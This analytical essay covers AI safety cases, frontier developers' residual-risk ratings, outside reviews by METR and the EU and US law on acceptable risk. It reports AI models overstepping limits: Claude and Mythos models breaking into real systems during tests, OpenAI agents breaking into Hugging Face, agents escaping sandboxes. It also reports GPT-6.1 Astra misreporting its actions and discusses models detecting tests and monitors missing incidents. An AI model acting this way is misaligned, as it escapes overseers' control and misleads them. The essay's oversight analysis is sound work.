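In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for this type of aircraft only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the manufacturer had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". People involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

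Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documentation that makes a system look safe without making it safer. The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft is an example. Defenders of safety cases usually reply that it was badly done, and Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 Nimrod crash concluded that a careful one would have found the danger and prevented the accident. That is a good defence of careful safety cases, but a company under pressure to release a model may produce a careless one, and anyone who reads only the conclusion can't tell the difference.

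Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to draw attention to the danger that remains. Clymer and colleagues have since proposed that reviewers of AI systems consider a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities examined and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. These objections don't seem a strong reason against using both. A second document containing the arguments that the system is dangerous would serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's dissent report.

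### Hazards that nobody listed

A safety case can address only the hazards that someone has thought of. Few people would have listed "agents turn a software installation service into a message board" as a risk before it happened. In thezvi's view, this reliance on listing risks is a continuing weakness of OpenAI's guidelines. Even the full set of measures might not make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though thezvi thinks it would greatly improve on current practice.

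Engineers reduce the problem by keeping a hazard log, a list they update with whatever tests, near misses and accidents reveal. They can also choose safeguards that work against many hazards. Cutting off a training system's internet access, for example, limits the damage from plans that nobody foresaw. But these measures don't show how much risk comes from hazards still missing from the list. In the biology example, if there is a 1% chance that the developer has overlooked a route to an attack, and such a route would carry a 1-in-500 yearly risk, that adds 20 in a million to the yearly risk, twice the whole limit.

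### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

There is little good evidence that safety cases themselves lower accident rates. Governments have often introduced them after a disaster, together with new inspectors and better equipment, so researchers can't easily separate their effect from that of the other changes. Major accidents are also too rare for a simple comparison. If an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, there is a 37% chance of 20 years without one even if safety cases have no effect.

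Decades of use in other industries don't prove that safety cases worked, which weakens the argument for using them in AI. Supporters can reply that most ways of regulating rare disasters are similarly hard to prove effective, and that a safety case is useful if it leads a company to find and fix a problem before release. Developers could check this more quickly than accident rates by counting how often a case led them to change a model or cancel a run, and how many planted errors its reviewers caught.

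### Models that change faster than their safety cases

A safety case that runs to hundreds of pages could easily be out of date before anyone finishes reviewing it. OpenAI, for example, was preparing to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra within about a month. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

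One answer is to update the safety case as the system changes. It can list in advance the events that would invalidate it, such as further training, a new tool or a published way around the filter, and developers can monitor for them automatically. Buhl and colleagues' buffer for a year of expected improvements serves the same purpose. But monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it detects, and in September OpenAI's training run continued for more than two hours after the alert.

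A company can also slow down until its reviewers catch up. That is expensive, but it follows from safety cases putting the burden of proof on the developer. If the old case no longer applies and the new one isn't ready, the developer has no argument that the model is acceptably safe.

### Whether anyone can make the case for a dangerous model

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects that companies would then carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval", and that regulators might favour some companies over others. Judging only whether a model is safe to release would also miss other dangers, such as the theft of research that helps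 somebody else build one.

Long, who is also part of York's safety engineering community, similarly doubts that the methods will transfer to advanced AI. Anyone who tries to apply them soon runs into unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work. Feakins and colleagues are more optimistic and think many of the older techniques can be adapted.

If Westover and Long are right, an honest reviewer would reject most safety cases for dangerous models, and the method would hold those models back. Westover objects that real reviewers won't be that strict. Much therefore depends on who has the power to refuse. OpenAI's guidelines give the power to veto a training run to senior leaders of the company that wants to carry it out.

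## What developers report about remaining risk, and how the reports were checked

Anthropic publishes two kinds of document about the risk from its models. A system card comes out with each new model and mainly describes what the model can do and how it behaves. A risk report covers the company's models and safeguards together, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. The second risk report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. Anthropic sums up its analysis of each kind of catastrophe with a rating such as "very low" or "low".

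### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for later reports. They judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has rated much the same risk several times since.

| Date | Models | Rating |
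|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | "very low" |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | "low" |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low" |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the model's rating rose in August even though the model had not changed. Anthropic attributed the rise to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK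 AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate in that test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't refute the "very low" rating. Anthropic acknowledged in August that the evidence could still plausibly support that older rating. The two ratings are easy to mix up. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally gave "low" where the full assessment gave "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June, seven weeks before changing its rating to "low".

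Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it did so retroactively, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Any rating from those months that assumed the classifiers were fully working understated the risk.

### What "low" means

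In the September system card, Anthropic rates "the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". The sentence gives no probability, time period or level of confidence, so two readers could agree with it even if one assumes a risk of 1 in 50 and the other 1 in 50,000.

The argument behind the August rating also consists largely of verbal probabilities. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. If they do have it, Anthropic considers its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. If Anthropic used that scale, and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of misalignment that the safeguards fail to contain could be as high as 4%. If "very unlikely" instead meant one in a thousand, the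 chance would be 0.04%.

Anthropic gives four arguments for its "very unlikely" judgement. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its tests of the current ones. The other two arguments are its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its analysis of how it trained these models, and it considers hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on either one. But it lists doubts that could undermine several of these arguments at once, including that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes.

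The August report includes a review by Claude, the family of models being assessed. The review may catch errors in the assessment's reasoning, but a misaligned Claude would have a reason not to point them out.

### What the sandbox results support

The best numerical evidence for Mythos 5.2 comes from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic published a second evaluation of this kind, called Siren, on 24 November. The Brazilian news report *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (Exame, 2026) gives Siren's results.

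| Model | Rating of misalignment risk | Misuse in the system card's test | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | "very low", then "low" | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | "low" | 21% | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 | "low" | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Both tests support the claim that Anthropic has greatly reduced this behaviour. Neither sets a bound on how often it occurs, because the rates depend on which scenarios are chosen. Exame notes that the tests don't estimate how often models do this in everyday use. In the first test, the rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model.

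Measured misuse fell almost 13-fold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but the risk rating stayed at "low". That rating may cover a wide range of risk, or Anthropic's growing doubts about its tests may have offset the better results. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, the new models' behaviour in real settings is harder to predict because they more often suspect they are being tested. Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, interpretability research, and tests by AISI, METR and a third organisation, Frontier Design. The rating alone doesn't show how much each of these counted.

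The filters on Fable 5.2, the version for general use, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic says they are just as robust, which amounts to claiming that the risk of misuse has not risen. That could well be true if the old filters mostly stopped harmless requests, but checking it would require measuring how many dangerous requests each version lets through, not just how many requests it blocks.

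### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy does use a number for one of its thresholds, "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold under two conditions. It must observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than, for example, more computing power.

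In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used other figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

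Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was. This helps explain why METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, although METR thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk is still low.

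METR also estimated the speed-up as of October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the speed-up could be above or below two. If Anthropic followed OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, it would have had to declare the threshold of two crossed.

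In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Expected progress counts under the policy, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without withdrawing what it had said in August.

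The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* to how the company handled this risk in the Mythos 5.2 system card, published the day before the amended filing. He tentatively agrees that the model's alignment risk is low, but he disputes the judgement about AI research and asks what number would trigger a threshold.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR spent about 11 weeks on the acceleration study. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of what Anthropic provided:

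- test scores for unreleased models
- records of computing power and staff numbers
- staff surveys on how much AI helped
- internal documents on research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models.

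METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but that most of the reasoning behind this figure is missing from the public version.

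Anthropic gives two general reasons for redacting its own risk reports. Some details could help people misuse AI, and others are too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing them. Its internal stress-testing team and some outside reviewers can read the full text, and Anthropic asks them whether the redactions are appropriate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions to METR's study on similar grounds. McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But McCandlish argues that publishing what is speeding up AI development could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that concerns METR.

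That is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but not to withhold a probability of catastrophe, which would not help a competitor train anything. The better argument against publishing the probability is that nobody knows it. McCandlish makes a similar point about the speed-up, saying it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI contributes. METR had the same difficulty and gave a range.

An earlier dispute shows how weak the basis for a rating can be. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February rating of "very low" for the risk from automated research. In an updated review, METR (2026) noted that the judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially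 before it could do all of it. By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating to "low".

Google also took part in an outside review, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This was a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment" for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a rogue deployment, AI agents inside a company operate without its knowledge or permission. Apart from redactions that METR noted, none of the four companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Results from one group's assessment of several companies are easier to compare than ratings that each company words for itself.

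### The model OpenAI withheld

By early October 2026, OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

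The passages that thezvi quotes from the interview give no figures for either problem, and they compare GPT-6.1 only with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can show that risk has risen, but not how much risk OpenAI would accept. If Astra had been less honest, the same test results for GPT-6.1 might have looked like progress.

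OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the company wasn't shipping the model because it would not have been good for users. By that account, OpenAI judged the model on product quality, and a safety standard would have led to the same decision. The two standards could lead to different decisions about a model that was excellent for its users but dangerous to everyone else.

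The decision is still useful evidence about OpenAI's review process. If a company releases every model it reviews, outsiders can't tell whether its reviewers have the power to refuse one. Here OpenAI gave up a major release because of its own tests. Some risk remained, since OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

### Whether anyone could prove a rating wrong

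The companies' statements differ in how easily evidence could contradict them.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 breaks out of sandboxes less often than Mythos 5 | Reduced | A fair repeat of the test that found no improvement |
| AI speeds up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two | Bounded, though the bound is on a speed-up and not on harm | A reliable estimate of two or more |
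| The risk from misalignment is "low" | A bound without a number | Nothing definite |
| Mythos 5.2 is fit for release | Accepted, by Anthropic | Anthropic withdraws the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra is not fit for release | Acceptance refused, by OpenAI | OpenAI releases it unchanged |

None of these statements is a claim that the risk is absent. METR could challenge the statement about research speed within three months because it included a number. The statement that risk is "low" can't be challenged in this way, but it also gives readers much less information.

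A catastrophe would discredit a "low" rating in most people's eyes, but it wouldn't strictly refute the rating, because unlikely events sometimes happen. People usually judge probabilities by looking at many of them together. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Anthropic's record is far too short for this test. Even if its seven ratings of misalignment risk counted as seven separate trials without a catastrophe, they would be compatible with a chance of catastrophe as high as 35% per trial, at 95% confidence. Several of the ratings cover the same model, so the evidence is weaker than that.

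Revisions provide a little more evidence. If a rating already reflects everything known about a model, later discoveries about that model should lower the rating about as often as they raise it. In August, Anthropic revised two ratings because of what it had learned about existing models and safeguards, and raised both. That would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the earlier ratings were optimistic. A published history of revisions over several years would be much more informative, particularly if the company distinguished revisions prompted by new abilities from those that corrected mistakes.

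Outside experts have sometimes been wrong too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Developers could build a better track record by forecasting smaller events that happen more often. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of how a future model would measure, which anyone with access could score once the model exists. A company could also predict how many times its agents will exceed their permissions in the next six months and publish the prediction with the result. A company that forecasts minor incidents well might still misjudge catastrophes, but one that regularly underestimated minor incidents would deserve less trust in its forecasts of catastrophes.

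### What reviewers need to see

A reviewer who receives only a finished risk report can check its reasoning but not whether anything is missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

Access to raw records can turn up facts that the developer has missed. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth in August, while putting together transcripts to share with METR. That break-in had happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said METR would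 have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful use. The January incident happened in a test, not in ordinary use, so it doesn't contradict METR's description, but it might have changed METR's confidence if anyone had known about it at the time.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but a search that misses up to half of such incidents could plausibly still find all four known ones. A reviewer could measure the miss rate better by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts.

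Reviewers also need to see models that the public can't use. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or that appear only in some situations. Its unreleased models can be considerably more capable than its public ones. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased model in the August report scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Recent internal models also raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

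Finally, reviewers need to be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones, so a favourable review is weaker evidence, even if the reviewers are honest. For the acceleration study, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, although Anthropic could still remove the evidence for them.

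## What the law says about acceptable risk and about calling a system safe

Two kinds of law apply when a developer calls the remaining risk "low". Acceptance rules require someone to decide whether a risk is acceptable before a system goes into use. Statement rules punish companies that mislead people about a risk, whatever its size. The European Union has detailed acceptance rules for AI, while American states rely mainly on statement rules.

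### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 9 requires the company that provides such a system to repeatedly assess and reduce the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including after it goes on sale. This process is much like the one ISO/IEC recommend.

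The safeguards must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical threshold, and the phrase doesn't specify who does the judging. In practice the provider usually decides, because it runs the process and, for most high-risk uses, checks its own compliance.

A provider can't just declare a risk acceptable. Like ISO/IEC, the Act puts technically feasible design changes first and information for users last. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants over 50 and 2% of younger ones. If retraining could feasibly close most of the gap, a warning to employers would not be enough. If a gap of half a percentage point remained after retraining, the provider would have to judge whether that was acceptable, and Article 9 gives little guidance on how to decide.

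National authorities can order a provider to deal with a risk even if its system complies with the Act, so compliance does not prove safety under European law either. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### The EU code of practice, step by step

Article 9 affects frontier models mostly through the products that companies build on them. The models themselves come under separate rules for general-purpose AI. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out a procedure. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with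 the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer takes these steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. The list always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of those four, it defines measurable risk tiers based at least partly on capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
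3. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.
4. It assesses the model and applies these acceptance criteria with a safety margin.
5. It continues to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

The second step is difficult for OpenAI because Astra has already reached Critical in cybersecurity, the top tier of OpenAI's scale. The company would need to define a higher tier to meet the code's requirement.

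The safety margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, testers failing to bring out everything it can do, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a tier starts where a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 45% in tests. If the developer allows 20% for improvement from better tools and 15% for weak testing, the adjusted score is 45 × 1.2 × 1.15, or about 62%, and the model counts as reaching the tier. If the developer allows only 5% for each, the score is just under 50% and the model stays below the tier. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't set its size, so the developer's choice of margin can determine whether a model reaches the tier.

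If the risk is unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must make it acceptable before going ahead. It can add safeguards, restrict access, or withhold or recall the model, and it then repeats the assessment. The rule covers development as well as release, so a developer can't wait until launch to decide whether the risk is acceptable. This matters because a model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

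### Who sets the level in Europe

The developer sets its own criteria and applies them. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, what margin it used and which foreseeable conditions would undermine the explanation.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model's sale or order its recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

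These powers let a public authority challenge a company's judgement, which American regulators mostly can't do. But neither the Act nor the code sets upper limits on risk like those of the British Health and Safety Executive, so two developers could accept risks that differ a thousandfold and each argue that its criteria were appropriate. If developers had to state even rough estimates of risk, the AI Office could at least compare them.

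### California's rule on false statements

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't require the risk that remains under the framework to be acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should also forbid the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks.

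SB 53 prohibits developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Legislators weakened the rule before passing it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted a company's statements if they are both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says that a model can't help terrorists, but has never looked at the test results, would probably fail the second condition.

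The rule covers less than it may seem to, because of how the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), SB 53's formal title, defines catastrophic risk. It means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

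- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager to commit suicide and a poisoning that kills 40 people. It also sets no numerical threshold for "material." A developer could therefore say that its model poses no catastrophic risk, in the statute's sense, while believing there is a one-in-ten-million chance of a massacre. Most readers would take that statement to mean that a massacre cannot happen.

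### New York removed its limit on risk

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a limit on acceptable risk, although the courts would have had to decide what level was unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the final version dropped the ban. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

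Neither state now prohibits releasing a frontier model for being too dangerous, as long as the developer documents it well and describes it honestly. A developer could still break the law by ignoring its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in it.

### "Stop calling it safe"

The disputes now in court mostly involve older and broader consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes a video he posted about the motion: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human. Stop selling it to kids."

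Under the legal test in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment, even if it isn't an outright lie. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

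Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, partly by presenting safety as a core part of its mission. The complaint quotes OpenAI's definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Read literally, this describes an effort to reduce risk without guaranteeing a particular result. Florida argues, in effect, that ordinary people take it as an assurance that the product is safe. The state has a stronger case where the advertising was more specific, as in a LinkedIn post about how ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe by default.

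The complaint also has a count that doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. Under Florida law, a practice can be unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they could not reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A court applying this test would decide whether ChatGPT's remaining risks were acceptable, but only after people had been hurt.

WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six orders that Attorney General Uthmeier wants. The most far-reaching would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, which would take the decision to accept a risk away from the company. Another would bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and require it to warn that ChatGPT is "unsafe, unreliable, and inaccurate". The warning is meant to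 correct advertising that ChatGPT is safe, but a parent would learn just as little from it about which harms are likely, and for whom.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident it had more safeguards in place. It also wants rules for the whole industry, not for one company. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court, which has to decide on the motion. Even if Uthmeier wins, the injunction might not apply outside Florida, and OpenAI develops its models in California.

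### More states, and a federal inquiry

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states want penalties and court orders against misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. They allege that OpenAI marketed the chatbot as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing that it could reinforce delusions or give dangerous medical advice.

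California's case, filed on 16 November, concerns risks to people who may never have used ChatGPT. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that while OpenAI's agents were escaping, the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, so the state doesn't have to rely only on harm to OpenAI's customers.

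Penalties under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is much less than SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each customer a statement misled, 400 customers would bring the total to $1 million.

The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. California still has to prove that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The break-in alone doesn't prove this, because a careful company can also have an accident. Evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about earlier escapes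 when the company gave those assurances would be much stronger.

CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Three sentences a developer might publish

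A developer can describe the same model in several ways, and the law treats those descriptions quite differently. The table shows how each would probably be treated, though courts have barely begun to apply these laws to frontier AI.

| Sentence | EU code of practice | SB 53 | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our model is safe" | Gives none of the required reasons | Risky if the context is catastrophic harm | The most exposed of the three |
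| "We judge the remaining risk low" | States a conclusion without criteria or a margin | Allowed if honest and reasonable | Misleading if the company hides strong contrary evidence |
| "We tested for X and found Y" | Supplies evidence but no decision | Allowed if accurate and not selective | Misleading if the company omits failed tests |

A developer challenged over the claim "our model is safe" could argue that it is puffery, meaning general praise that no sensible buyer relies on. That defence works better for "the world's best coffee" than for a product that gives medical advice. The developer's own risk report could also be used against it. If the report describes a serious route to a biological attack, the developer would struggle to say in good faith that the model is simply safe. ISO/IEC's advice to avoid using the word "safe" on its own is therefore also good legal advice.

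"We judge the remaining risk low" is an opinion, and it is vague enough to be hard to prove false. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about company disclosures to investors, the US Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can be misleading if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The ruling applies to securities law, but the reasoning fits risk ratings well, because readers of "low" will assume that the company did serious work to reach it. A company whose rating rests mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as Anthropic's February rating for automated research did, is better protected if it says so next to the rating.

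A statement like "We tested for X and found Y" can be checked, so it is easy to defend if true and to refute if false. But a company can mislead readers with accurate statements by leaving out other findings. If it runs 20 tests for dangerous biological abilities, gets worrying results in four and publishes only the other 16, readers will think the model is safer than the tests showed. It also misleads them if it reports no failures in 100 trials without mentioning that the failure rate could still be 3%, or that the model often suspected it was being tested.

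The sentence reporting the test result is probably the easiest of the three to defend in an American court, but it wouldn't satisfy the EU code because it leaves out whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that sells in both places has to make that judgement for the AI Office and will be tempted to keep it out of public statements in the United States.

### Whether liability makes companies accurate or silent

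A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to say nothing about that risk. A company that publishes a frank estimate takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids.

SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring some disclosures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They must also report to the state, normally every three months, on their assessments of the risk from using models internally. The California Assembly's analysis notes that the state receives only summaries of these assessments, and that the summaries are confidential. The public therefore learns least about internal use, which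 Anthropic considers the more likely source of catastrophe for several kinds of misalignment.

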